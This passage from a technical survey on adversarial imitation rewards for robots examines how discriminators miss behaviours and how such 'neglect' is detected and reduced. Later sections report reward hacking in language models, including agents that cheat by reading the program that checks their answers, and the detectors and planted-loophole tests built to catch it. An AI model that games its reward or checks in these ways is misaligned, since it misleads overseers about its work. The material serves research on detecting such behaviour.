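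| RoboStriker, boxing | Rotation and velocity of each joint and trunk rotation rate, over two steps | 0.2 | 0.8 times the sum of: landing a punch 50, punching towards the opponent 1.5, facing the opponent 1.2, approaching 0.5, force of blows 0.3, outcome 0.3, being hit −8 |
| SkillX | 136 numbers per step, over several steps | Not published | Not published |
| Humanoid Dodgeball | Joint positions over two steps | 10 | Escape direction 60, distance from the ball 50, moving threatened body parts away 40, plus recovery terms |

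SkillX's 136 numbers are the positions and velocities of 25 joints, the coordinates of 26 body parts, the trunk's velocity and rotation rate, and whether each foot is touching the ground, with nothing about the ball.

AHC's walking reward also has 18 penalties. Humanoid Dodgeball has nine that always apply, and two more for bad posture that apply once the ball is no longer a threat. The next table gives the weights of the main ones.

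| What the penalty covers | AHC, walking | Humanoid Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | 0.00001 | None |
| Mechanical power | 0.000025 | None |
| Excess torque | 1 | 5, from 85% of the limit |
| Joint position near or past its limit | 2 | 10, from 90% of the limit |
| Joint speed near or past its limit | 1 | 5, from 90% of the limit |
| Foot slip | 0.25 | 10 |
| Collisions | 15 each | None |
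| Change in motor commands | 0.03 | 0.1 |

How much a term affects the reward depends on both its weight and the quantity it multiplies. AHC's torque weight is very small, and if all 20 joints exerted 30 newton-metres, the penalty would be 0.18 per step, compared with a maximum of 5 from the discriminator. A collision subtracts 15, which is more than the discriminator, speed and turning rewards can add together in one step. Weights from different systems can't be compared directly, because the formulas differ. Humanoid Dodgeball divides the change in motor commands by the length of a time step before squaring it, and AHC doesn't. At 50 steps a second, that difference alone makes the same change count 2,500 times as much in Humanoid Dodgeball.

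A robot can neglect even behaviour that the reward measures if the reward for it is small. In AHC, a robot learns walking and getting up together, and the rewards for getting up are larger. When one network estimated future reward for both tasks, the robot tended to neglect walking. Giving each task its own estimator fixed this.

RoboStriker's boxing reward has no penalties for torque, joint limits or slipping, but Yin and colleagues penalised similar faults at an earlier stage instead of leaving them to the discriminator. They first trained a network to follow recordings of professional boxers, with penalties for abrupt commands, joint-limit violations, self-collisions and unwanted contact with the ground. They then trained a second network to reproduce these movements from a code of 32 numbers, and froze it. The boxing policy only chooses the code, so the movements available to it already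 reflect the earlier penalties. The average change in torque from one step to the next was 0.93, compared with 7.45 for a policy that controlled the robot's 29 joints directly.

### What the penalties cover

AHC penalises some things that its discriminator could already detect, as well as things it can't. Of the 18 penalties, 12 concern things that the discriminator receives at most indirectly, such as torque. From five steps of joint positions, it can't calculate how far the trunk is tilting, whether a foot is slipping or how hard the foot hits an obstacle. The other six penalties concern joint speed, joint acceleration, joint limits (two penalties) and the positions of the arm and hip joints, all of which it could calculate.

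Some of those six may be there because a discriminator can receive a feature and still enforce it poorly, as with the jerky arms of Merel and colleagues' humanoid. That doesn't explain the arm penalty, which pulls the arms towards a fixed default pose. People swing their arms when they walk, so if the recordings show this, the penalty works against the discriminator.

Some of the terms on the list are probably there out of habit. For getting up, AHC groups its rewards the same way as HoST, an earlier system that taught humanoids to stand up without a discriminator. One group consists of hand-written "style" terms for the hips, knees, shoulders and feet, although the discriminator is there to provide style. If these terms also came from HoST, they can't have been a response to anything the discriminator neglected. The team might still have tried removing them and found that the robot got worse,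 but the paper reports no such test.

The penalties for exceeding limits look more like hardware protection. In Humanoid Dodgeball they are zero until a joint reaches 85% or 90% of its limit. Recordings of people contain no information about a robot's motors, so a discriminator trained on them cannot learn those limits. These penalties are a sensible precaution even if no robot has ever exceeded a limit.

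### Stated reasons and missing terms

Yin and colleagues explain unusually clearly why they wrote some of RoboStriker's reward terms. They say simple rewards for contact often lead a robot to push, lean on or bump into its opponent instead of punching. So a hit counts only if the robot's fist touches the opponent's torso while moving fast relative to the robot's own torso. Walking into the opponent with fists out doesn't count as a hit. To prevent what they call "passive exploitation", they reward closeness to the opponent only when a fist is moving towards it.

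These terms repair the *task* reward. The discriminator receives no information about the opponent, and nobody expected it to tell a punch from a shove. So even when a paper gives a reason for adding a term, that reason may be evidence that the policy exploited something other than the discriminator.

Humanoid Dodgeball provides the clearest test of a hand-written term. Its *capture-point* reward applies after the ball has passed. The capture point is roughly where the robot would have to put its weight to stop, and the reward is highest when that point lies midway between the feet. When Zhang and colleagues trained a robot without this term, it fell substantially more often, whether it had a long or a short time to react.

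The discriminator receives joint positions but not the trunk's speed, so it can't calculate the capture point. The people in the recordings presumably kept their balance, so matching their movements might have kept the robot upright too. This coupling between movement and balance evidently wasn't enough, even with other rewards for slowing down and straightening the trunk. It's unclear whether balance drifted or better dodging displaced it. Displacement is plausible because the two rewards for escaping can total about 460 in a single step, compared with 10 from the discriminator.

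Energy use may be another case. Humanoid Dodgeball doesn't penalize power, and it penalizes torque only above 85% of the limit. Zhang and colleagues compared it with PAC-MAN, a rival dodging system that also uses a discriminator. The table shows the results for a simulated Unitree G1.

| Time before the ball arrives | Dodged, Humanoid Dodgeball | Dodged, PAC-MAN | Power, Humanoid Dodgeball | Power, PAC-MAN |
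|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.8 s | 64.6% | 36.8% | 588 W | 320 W |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 95.1% | 79.2% | 508 W | 313 W |
| 1.2 s or more | 95.6% | 81.9% | 399 W | 305 W |

Zhang and colleagues describe the extra power as a trade-off for better dodging, and plan to look for a better balance. But they averaged power over successful dodges only, so Humanoid Dodgeball's average includes difficult balls that would have hit the PAC-MAN robot, and dodging those probably takes more power. The comparison is fairest in the last row, where both robots dodge most balls, and the gap there is still 31%. Training the Humanoid Dodgeball robot with a power penalty would show how much of that gap could be closed without the robot being hit more often.

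Neither the AHC paper nor the Humanoid Dodgeball paper reports a run without the penalties for torque limits, slipping or joint limits, and the AHC paper doesn't report one without its collision penalty either. The penalties are therefore weak evidence that the robots would neglect these things without them. Escontrela and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a proper test, and in it the robot trained with the discriminator used less energy than the one trained with the hand-written terms. But they tested a four-legged robot, and their discriminator received much more information about the trunk than AHC's does. A humanoid falls more easily, so their result may not apply to humanoids.

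### When the discriminator helps with things it can't detect

A discriminator reward can also improve behaviour that its inputs don't measure. When Yin and colleagues removed this reward from RoboStriker, the share of punches that landed fell from 68.5% to 49.0%. The robot still approached its opponent, but its strikes became erratic. The discriminator had never received the opponent's position and had only rewarded the robot for moving like a boxer, but moving that way presumably helps punches land.

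SkillX shows a larger effect. With only the task rewards, the robot succeeded in 5% of dribbling trials and 9% of shooting trials. Adding an ordinary AMP discriminator raised these rates to 94% and 87%, although the discriminator received no information about the ball. In both systems, the task reward measured the result, and the discriminator seems to have helped the robot find a good way to achieve it. Builders may therefore add a discriminator to help the robot learn the task, just as they may add task terms to make up for what the discriminator lacks.

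The first trapping test was easy to pass. It required only that the ball slow to less than 0.3 metres per second within 20 seconds, which a ball might do by itself. The robot without a discriminator succeeded in 97% of trials, the ordinary AMP robot in 99%, and SkillX in all of them. Ye and colleagues then ran a stricter test, in which the ball had to slow down soon after the robot touched it and stay within half a metre for at least half a second. SkillX's success rate fell to 63%, and the ordinary AMP robot's to 31%. Most of the AMP robot's apparent traps had left the ball moving too fast or too far away.

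### Missing movements

A robot can match the expert well at every moment and still leave out much of what the expert did. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) calls this *mode collapse*. The policy settles on a narrow set of movements that reliably fool the discriminator and drops the rest of what the expert demonstrated.

An ideal co-trained discriminator would discourage this, as it did with the two-chord loop. But a robot that always dodges backwards earns nothing for dodging forwards until it can do so passably, and in the meantime the backward jump may earn it a large task reward.

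Li and colleagues also discuss *saturation*, their name for the discriminator overconfidence that appeared in Diwan and colleagues' experiments. They say it is worst early in training and on difficult tasks such as walking over rough ground. A hand-written reward can still guide the agent during that period, which is another reason to include one, even when neglect is not a concern.

Zhang and colleagues had 90 recordings of people dodging in four directions. With a single discriminator, their robot made very few forward dodges. They then trained one discriminator for each direction and, at each moment, used the one for the direction the robot should move. The dodges were then spread much more evenly across the four directions, and the robot avoided more balls and fell less often.

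Besides protecting variety, choosing the discriminator by escape direction makes the style reward depend on whether the dodge is appropriate, which amounts to adding an input. A single discriminator receives joint positions but no information about the ball, so it gives a well-performed backward jump the same score whether or not it is the right dodge for that ball. The experiment can't separate the effect of this added information from that of having four networks instead of one. A single discriminator that also received the escape direction would be a useful comparison.

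SkillX likewise uses a separate discriminator for trapping, dribbling and shooting. Replacing them with a single discriminator reduced success from 88.0% to 79.5% on a task that combined dribbling and shooting. On a longer task that began with a trap, success fell only from 81.7% to 79.3%, a difference that could be due to chance even with 1,000 trials each. When each skill was tested alone, shooting success fell from 95% to 87%, while trapping and dribbling stayed at 100%.

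## How neglect is detected

Designers need information beyond the training reward to detect neglect. A robot waiter with a perfectly matched gait gets a D of 0.5 however much it spills. A low D isn't a reliable sign of neglect either, because the discriminator may be using a difference that nobody cares about, like the memorised blocks.

### A fresh classifier for the withheld features

In the most direct test, the designers wait until the agent has finished training, then train a new classifier to tell the expert from the agent, giving it the features they withheld from the discriminator. They never use the classifier's output as a reward, so the agent can't learn to fool it.

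Suppose the restaurant's builders record whether each trip ends in a spill. The waiters spill on 2% of trips and the robot on 30%. The best rule for guessing who made a trip from this record attributes every trip with a spill to the robot and every other trip to a waiter. It correctly identifies 30% of the robot's trips and 98% of the waiters', and the average of the two, the *balanced accuracy*, is 64%. If the robot and the waiters spilled equally often, no rule based on spills could do better than 50%.

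For a single yes-or-no feature, comparing the two spill rates is enough. A classifier is useful when there are dozens of withheld features, or when the difference lies in a combination of features. For example, the waiters might tilt the tray into each turn while the robot tilts it outwards. Both tilt left half the time and turn left half the time, but tilt and turning direction together separate them perfectly. So the classifier should receive the gait as well as the tray. If a second classifier that receives only the gait does worse, the tray accounts for the difference.

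The builders have to test the classifier on trips it didn't train on, because it could otherwise memorise the recordings. They also need enough test trips to distinguish its accuracy from the 50% expected by chance. With 50 trips each for the robot and the waiters, the standard error of the 64% accuracy is about 3.4 points, so the difference is clear. If the robot spilled on 8% of trips, the classifier's accuracy would be only 53%, which would be hard to tell from chance.

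Balanced accuracy measures how reliably the behaviour differs, which can be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. A robot that never spills would score 51%, although it is better than the waiters, while one that tips a whole tray over a guest on 1% of trips, which no waiter does, would score only 50.5%. Diwan and colleagues' retrained discriminator separated an AMP policy from the recordings perfectly, even though it used features that the reward had measured. Perfect accuracy on withheld features might likewise come from a trivial difference. The builders should check the direction and size of each difference before deciding whether it matters.

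Evaluators should also test earlier versions of the robot. If it spilled on 5% of trips before adversarial training and on 30% afterwards, training made the spilling worse, which is neglect. If the rate fell from 60% to 30%, training reduced the spilling.

### Features that nobody recorded

The classifier needs the same feature from both the expert and the agent. For example, motion capture records the position of a waiter's hand but not how hard it squeezes, so the classifier has no expert data to compare with the readings from the robot's force sensors.

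The builders then need an outside measure. They could look up the force at which the glasses break, or ask a few waiters to carry a glass fitted with a pressure sensor. From the breaking force they could judge whether the robot's grip is dangerous, which is probably what they care about, but not whether it grips like a waiter.

Human judges have to assess behaviour that no convenient sensor can measure, such as whether the robot makes guests feel crowded. They can also notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but only those they can perceive, so they would easily see a lurching walk on video but not a grip of 50 newtons. Judges may also be biased if they know which clips show the robot, so for questions about movement, the builders could show both the robot and the waiters as identical stick figures.

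### Distances between rewards

A designer can also examine the reward instead of the behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance between two reward functions, called EPIC, that takes no further training to compute. It starts from a *coverage distribution*, a collection of transitions on which to compare the rewards. The first step removes any shaping from each reward R by calculating

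C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping changes the first term and the averages by amounts that cancel. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

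The restaurant owner's true reward gave walking a weight of 0.8 and upright glasses a weight of 0.6. If the two features vary independently and by equal amounts in the coverage distribution, comparing this reward with one that counts only walking gives a ρ of 0.8 and a distance of 0.32. If all the transitions come from waiters who never tilt their trays, the upright-glasses feature doesn't vary, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. The comparison detects the missing feature only if the coverage includes some badly carried trays.

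Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards from AIRL, which learns its reward as part of a discriminator. The task was to move a point round a wall to a goal. They compared AIRL's reward with two rewards learned in other ways and with Mirage, a reward they designed to defeat EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, measured on random movements, and the average true reward of agents trained on it.

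| Reward | Distance | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent trained on the finished reward | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from true reward values | 0.04 | | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
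| Mirage | 0.02 | | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The agents trained alongside AIRL's rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, so anyone who watched only those agents would have concluded that the rewards were good. But new agents trained on the same rewards failed badly, as their distances from the true reward predicted. A distance of 0.78 implies a slightly negative correlation with the true reward, about −0.2. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards were reasonable along the routes the original agents took and unreliable elsewhere. The maze came from Fu and colleagues, who reported much better results for AIRL in changed environments, so the outcome probably depends on details of training.

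EPIC missed the flaw in Mirage, which gives too much reward at one spot, because random movements rarely reach that spot. With expert movements, the EPIC distance was even smaller, at 0.00005. A mixture of random and expert movements got around the wall and then strayed from the goal, and the distance rose to 0.40.

Even with good coverage, EPIC needs a true reward to compare with, and if the owner forgot to include spilling in that reward, the distance won't include it either. A large distance may also be harmless, because Gleave and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. With a discount of 0.99 and ideal coverage, even a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 16 times the typical reward for one step. EPIC is a poor fit for GAIL's final discriminator, because the discriminator's reward is constant when the agent matches the expert perfectly,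 and any correlation with the true reward comes from noise or from behaviour the agent has abandoned.

### Training a new agent on the finished reward

The new agents in that table came from a *retraining test*, in which researchers freeze the reward, train a fresh agent on it, and see what the agent does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this test in detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, but their rewards came from simulated preferences between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, not from discriminators.

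On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained while the reward was being learned. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new ones worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed at 2,000. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running. They think the reward model therefore had too few examples of the path from bad running to good. A co-trained discriminator could have the same weakness if it trains only on the agent's latest behaviour.

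In another test, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. Some new agents earned almost no true reward, because the reward network had assigned high values at random to the other room, which the original agent seldom visited. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

Retraining and EPIC can give different results. In a small grid world, EPIC distances from the true reward grew once the original agent had trained for more than 400,000 steps, but new agents trained on those rewards did no worse. The result of retraining can also depend on how long the new agents train. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected hand-written rewards and then trained new agents on them. These agents were near-optimal in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic, but performance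 in the glucose simulation deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

If the robot waiter keeps its tray level, retraining could help to explain why. The waiters' gait may steady the tray, or the robot may have kept the habit from behaviour cloning. A new robot that starts from random movements has no such habit, so if it matches the gait and still carries the tray level, that is evidence that the two are coupled. The builders should let the discriminator keep learning during this test, because the robot might exploit a frozen one, as happened with the very long replies.

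### Inspecting what a reward responds to

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examines learned reward functions with two kinds of tool. *Saliency maps* mark the parts of an input where a small change or a blur alters the reward most. *Counterfactual inputs* are situations constructed to test a guess about what the reward depends on. The reward networks were trained on an expert's play to predict a known true reward, which should be easier than learning a reward from demonstrations alone.

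In one grid world, the agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The saliency map suggested that the reward network's output depended only on the picture after each move, and Michaud and colleagues guessed that it gave a high reward whenever no goal was visible. They confirmed this with an edited picture that had no goal, for which the network's reward was close to 1. In the video game Seaquest, the reward network's output depended mostly on the score display.

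Neither discovery predicted how well an agent trained on the reward would perform. In a version of the grid world with two goals, the faulty reward gave very inaccurate values, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Hiding the Seaquest score made the learned reward much noisier, yet the agent trained on it scored 540, which was 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved under the same conditions. The corresponding figure with the score visible was 41%.

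Saliency maps are also easy to over-interpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that explanations based on them are often subjective and impossible to falsify, and recommended using the maps only for exploration. The reward can instead be built from parts that people can read, such as decision trees, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance.

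Inspection seems most useful for finding an input that the discriminator receives but doesn't use. The builders of the restaurant robot could take a picture of it in mid-stride, edit the picture to show wine spilled on the tray, and compare the values of D for the two versions. If D doesn't change across a wide range of such pictures, spilling is probably unmeasured despite the camera. If D does change, they still need to check that the wine caused the change and not the editing. Inspection is unnecessary when the feature map leaves out the tray altogether.

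### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Another approach treats neglect as unusual behaviour. After their experiments with hand-written proxy rewards, Pan and colleagues built an anomaly detector that compares a new policy with a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, if not outstanding. The detector runs the new policy, calculates at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same state, and combines these differences into one score.

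The test set contained 74 policies, 38 of them problematic, from simulations of traffic and COVID-19 response. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Two detectors average the differences, one using the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the other using the similar Hellinger distance. The third subtracts the smallest Hellinger distance from the largest.

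| Fault in the proxy reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge: wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge: speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge: speed replaces journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Motorway bottleneck: wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
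| COVID-19: political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The second and last rows are the closest to a discriminator with missing inputs, and no detector did well on both. The range may work better on COVID-19 because a policy that imposes restrictions early differs sharply from the trusted one for only a short time, and an average would dilute that difference.

These figures are rough. The AUROC in the first row comes from only 21 pairs of policies, so reversing one pair would change it by almost 5 points. One of the researchers labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier. Pan and colleagues plot false alarms against detections at every threshold, but each task has only 3 to 16 acceptable policies, so one false alarm changes the false alarm rate by 6 to 33 points.

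This work did not use a discriminator reward, but its method could be adapted to one. A cloned policy could serve as the trusted policy, and its actions include the arm movements that the walking discriminator never receives. However, the detector would flag improvements as readily as faults, so someone would still have to review the results.

### Reconstructing a reward from a language model

Researchers have built many more detectors for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the reward, than for neglect. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) presents one for language models trained on human preferences. In this training, a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

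IR3 first collects replies from the language model before and after this training. A new network receives one "after" reply and four "before" replies to the same prompt, and learns to identify the "after" one. Its ideal score for a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A discriminator's ideal logit has the same form, so this step is similar to training the fresh classifier described above. IR3 treats the score as the reward that the model learned to pursue.

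A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, then splits each score into contributions from a small number of features. Beigi and colleagues calculate each feature's average contribution to the scores of known hacks. A feature is suspect if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual contribution. For a model that wrote overlong replies, they found 22 suspect features, which corresponded to habits such as restating a point and adding needless caveats.

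In tests on five known reward models, the reconstruction's ranking of replies had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the models' own rankings. Detection had an AUROC of 0.91 in a simulated case of over-optimisation, 0.88 for overlong replies and 0.86 for excessive refusals. Using the original reward as the detector gave 0.68 to 0.72. The abstract claims a precision above 90%, but the detection results don't include a precision at any threshold or a false-alarm rate.

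Beigi and colleagues also tried four repairs. The first retrains the model on the reward without the suspect features, the second subtracts those features as a penalty, and the third caps their total contribution. The fourth samples 16 replies to each prompt, picks the one with the highest penalised reward and trains the model to copy it. In the table, the "gap" is the difference between the reward the model was trained on and a better measure of quality in the simulated case.

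| Version | Gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Suspect features removed | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Suspect features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Suspect features capped | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Best replies copied | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The penalty worked best here, but copying gave most of the benefit using about 5 to 10 GPU-hours instead of 20 to 50. It also had the highest win rate, 71.8%, in a comparison of equal-length replies.

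IR3 needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem, so it can't find neglect that nobody has noticed. It also attributes every systematic change in behaviour to reward. If a robot's tray had merely drifted to one side, the reconstructed reward would favour tilting it.

### Spotting hacks in an agent's transcript

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate for a detector that reads transcripts of language-model agents solving tasks by typing commands into a computer. The transcripts come from a public collection called Terminal-Wrench, and some of the agents cheat, for instance by reading the program that checks their answers. Belenky and colleagues trained a small network on 5,689 transcripts and tested it on 690 from other tasks.

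The detector caught 83% of the 223 hacked runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. On a subset of 442 runs, it caught 91% of the hacked ones, while GPT-5.4, a far more expensive model, caught 71% when asked to judge the same transcripts. A 5% false-alarm rate is still high if hacking is rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs were hacked, the detector would catch 83 hacks and raise 495 false alarms.

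Most of this success depended on the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the detection rate fell to 9%. A new detector trained without the reasoning reached 23%. These figures are more relevant to a robot that doesn't write down its reasons, although joint movements and typed commands are very different data. The hacked runs also came from agents that had been told to hack, with the instruction deleted afterwards. Agents that hack unprompted may behave differently.

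Researchers can avoid relying on a detector's judgement by planting loopholes in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes test environments with deliberate loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and software that records each time an agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to command-line tasks. This method accurately records the use of planted loopholes but does not detect the use of any others.

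The restaurant robot's builders could similarly test for neglect by putting glasses on the tray in their simulator, hiding them from the discriminator and counting every spill. They would then know the robot's exact spill rate, at least for the kinds of glass they thought to simulate.

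## Ways to reduce neglect and how well they work

A designer whose robot waiter spills drinks has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. If the discriminator receives no information about the tray, the designer can add an input that describes it. If the discriminator relies on irrelevant differences, it has to be trained differently. If the robot's way of carrying the tray drifted during training, the designer needs a way to prevent the drift. And if carrying the tray steadily reduces the reward for walking, the designer has to decide how much of that reward to give up. Researchers have tested remedies for the first three causes but not the fourth, and they have seldom tested them on neglect.

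### Choosing which features to add

Haug and colleagues use teaching risk to decide which features a learner should receive next. The designer lists the features that could be added, for instance by installing sensors, and calculates how much each would lower the teaching risk. The learner gets the feature that lowers it most and trains again, and the process repeats.

Suppose the restaurant's owner gives walking a weight of 0.7, level glasses 0.5, keeping clear of guests 0.4 and quietness 0.3, so that the squares add up to about 1. A learner that receives only the walking feature has a teaching risk of 0.71. Adding a tray sensor would lower the risk to 0.50. Adding a guest rating that counts the three missing features equally would instead lower it to 0.14, because a robot that matches the waiters' rating can do worse on one of the three only by doing better on another. So a crude overall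 score may be a better addition than a precise measurement of the most important missing feature.

Haug and colleagues tested this greedy choice on 20-by-20 grids, with 70 features available to add. It clearly beat adding features at random. Simulating a full round of training for every available feature and picking the one that gave the best performance did slightly better, but this method needs 70 simulated rounds to choose the first feature and 69 to choose the second.

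The slower method has the advantage of taking coupling into account, which matters for neglect. Teaching risk would favour adding a tray sensor even for a robot whose flexible wrist already keeps the glasses upright, while a simulated round of training would show that the sensor added nothing. A quicker check is to run the fresh-classifier test first and consider only features on which the trained agent differs from the expert.

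Both methods assume that the designer knows the true reward weights. Rough weights may be enough to rank a few sensors, but a forgotten feature has no weight, so neither method would choose it.

### Learning a missing feature from people

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for cases where a person can see that something is wrong but can't write a formula for it. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The program estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If the fit is poor, it infers that a feature is missing and prompts the person to teach it that feature.

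The person teaches the new feature with *feature traces*. For the laptop, they place the arm directly above it, where the feature is strongest, and move the arm away until the distance seems safe. A neural network is then trained to assign each state a number between 0 and 1 that decreases along every trace. One trace of 21 states gives 210 pairs of states in a known order, so ten such traces provide over 2,000 training examples. The program adds the new feature to its reward and uses the person's original push to adjust the feature's weight.

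Bobu and colleagues taught a physical robot arm with seven joints six features, including keeping a cup upright and staying clear of a person. They report that rewards built from these features generalised better and needed much less human input than rewards learned from demonstrations and the raw state. A longer paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), reports the same advantage and extends the method to rewards learned before the robot starts work.

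The method finds only omissions somebody notices and corrects, and it can't build a feature from information the robot's sensors don't provide. The learned feature has its own weight in the reward and doesn't go through a discriminator. To use it as a discriminator input, the robot's builders would need to calculate it for the waiters too, and the old recordings may not contain the data needed.

### Why extra inputs can make learning harder

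Adding an input can't make an ideal discriminator less accurate and often makes it more accurate. Suppose the waiters and the robot differ by half a standard deviation on each of many independent inputs, all with bell-shaped distributions. The table gives an ideal discriminator's accuracy and its output for a typical step by the robot.

| Inputs | Accuracy | D for a typical robot step |
|---|---|---|
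| 1 | 60% | 0.47 |
| 20 | 87% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.000004 |

The robot is equally close to the waiters on every input in all three rows. But with 100 inputs, the positive reward −log(1 − D) is almost zero for nearly everything the robot does, so a small improvement barely increases the reward. The block-stacking robot may have had this problem when its discriminator received the full state of the arm and the robot learned only to lift.

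The effect also depends on whether the demonstrations came from trained agents or people. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. With demonstrations from trained agents, giving the discriminator actions as well as states improved performance on most tasks. On two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, adding actions made performance worse. The researchers suspect that differences in episode length forced the agent to move at a different speed from the person, so it couldn't match the person's actions.

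Giving the discriminator an extra input is therefore safest when the agent can physically match the demonstrations on that measurement. Otherwise, the designer can give the measurement its own reward term, as robot builders do with hand-written penalties. The spill sensor would then affect the reward without helping the discriminator distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrations.

### Regularising the discriminator

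*Regularisation* is the general name for methods that limit how closely a network fits its training data. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared seven kinds for the discriminator:

- A gradient penalty discourages sharp changes in the output.
- Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights to limit how fast the output can change.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the inputs and internal units during training.
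- Weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero.
- Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of examples.
- An entropy bonus rewards uncertain outputs.
- Xu and Denil's positive-unlabelled method treats the agent's data as a mixture of successes and failures.

Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse. This surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation, although both are standard tools. Dropout worked best when it hid half of the inputs at a time, perhaps because the discriminator then couldn't depend on a single revealing input. No regulariser helped much on the four easiest robots. With human demonstrations, regularisation mattered more and the positive-unlabelled method did best.

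In a 2021 study, a very low discriminator learning rate partly replaced regularisation. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best when it learned at least 100 times more slowly than the policy. This is easy to try, and it may explain why regularisers seemed indispensable in some earlier comparisons. Newer work hasn't shown any one method to be clearly best. Chirra and colleagues found in 2025 that the best choice of reward formula depended on the regulariser.

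Another approach is an *information bottleneck*, which adds noise to the discriminator's internal description of its inputs to limit how much information gets through. VAIL, a variant of GAIL, uses one. A bottleneck tends to keep whatever best separates the two groups, which may not be what the designer cares about. If waiters spill on 2% of trips and the robot on 30%, knowing whether a trip ended in a spill gives only 0.12 bits of information about who made it. An irrelevant quirk in the robot's gait that always identifies it gives a full bit, so a tight bottleneck would probably drop the information about spills first.

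General regularisers have the same limitation, because they make the discriminator smoother or less certain without any information about which differences are irrelevant. TRAIL's constraint gets that information from the early frames, which is probably why it helped so much with the extra blocks. The large comparison scored agents on the task reward, so it shows which regularisers help agents learn but not whether any reduces neglect.

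### Staying close to a reference policy

The restaurant robot's builders can first use behaviour cloning to teach it to keep its tray level, but adversarial training may soon undo this. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, agents that started from cloned policies usually got worse quickly because their first updates relied on untrained networks. The builders could reduce both this early decline and slower drift by penalising the robot for departing from a *reference policy* whose behaviour they already find acceptable.

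Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base such a penalty on occupancy measures. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises

proxy reward − λ × √χ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² is the average of p_agent/p_reference − 1 over the agent's steps. If the agent's occupancy measure equals the reference policy's, χ² is 0. If the agent spends all its time on half of what the reference policy does, each of its steps is twice as common as before, and χ² is 1.

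ORPO estimates the ratio with a discriminator trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. This discriminator can receive features that the imitation discriminator can't. For example, nobody recorded the tilt of the waiters' trays, but the restaurant's simulator can record it for both the current robot and the cloned one. The penalty could then keep the current robot's tray tilt close to the clone's.

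The method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the reference policy's steps, and let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

(1/r) × [G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],
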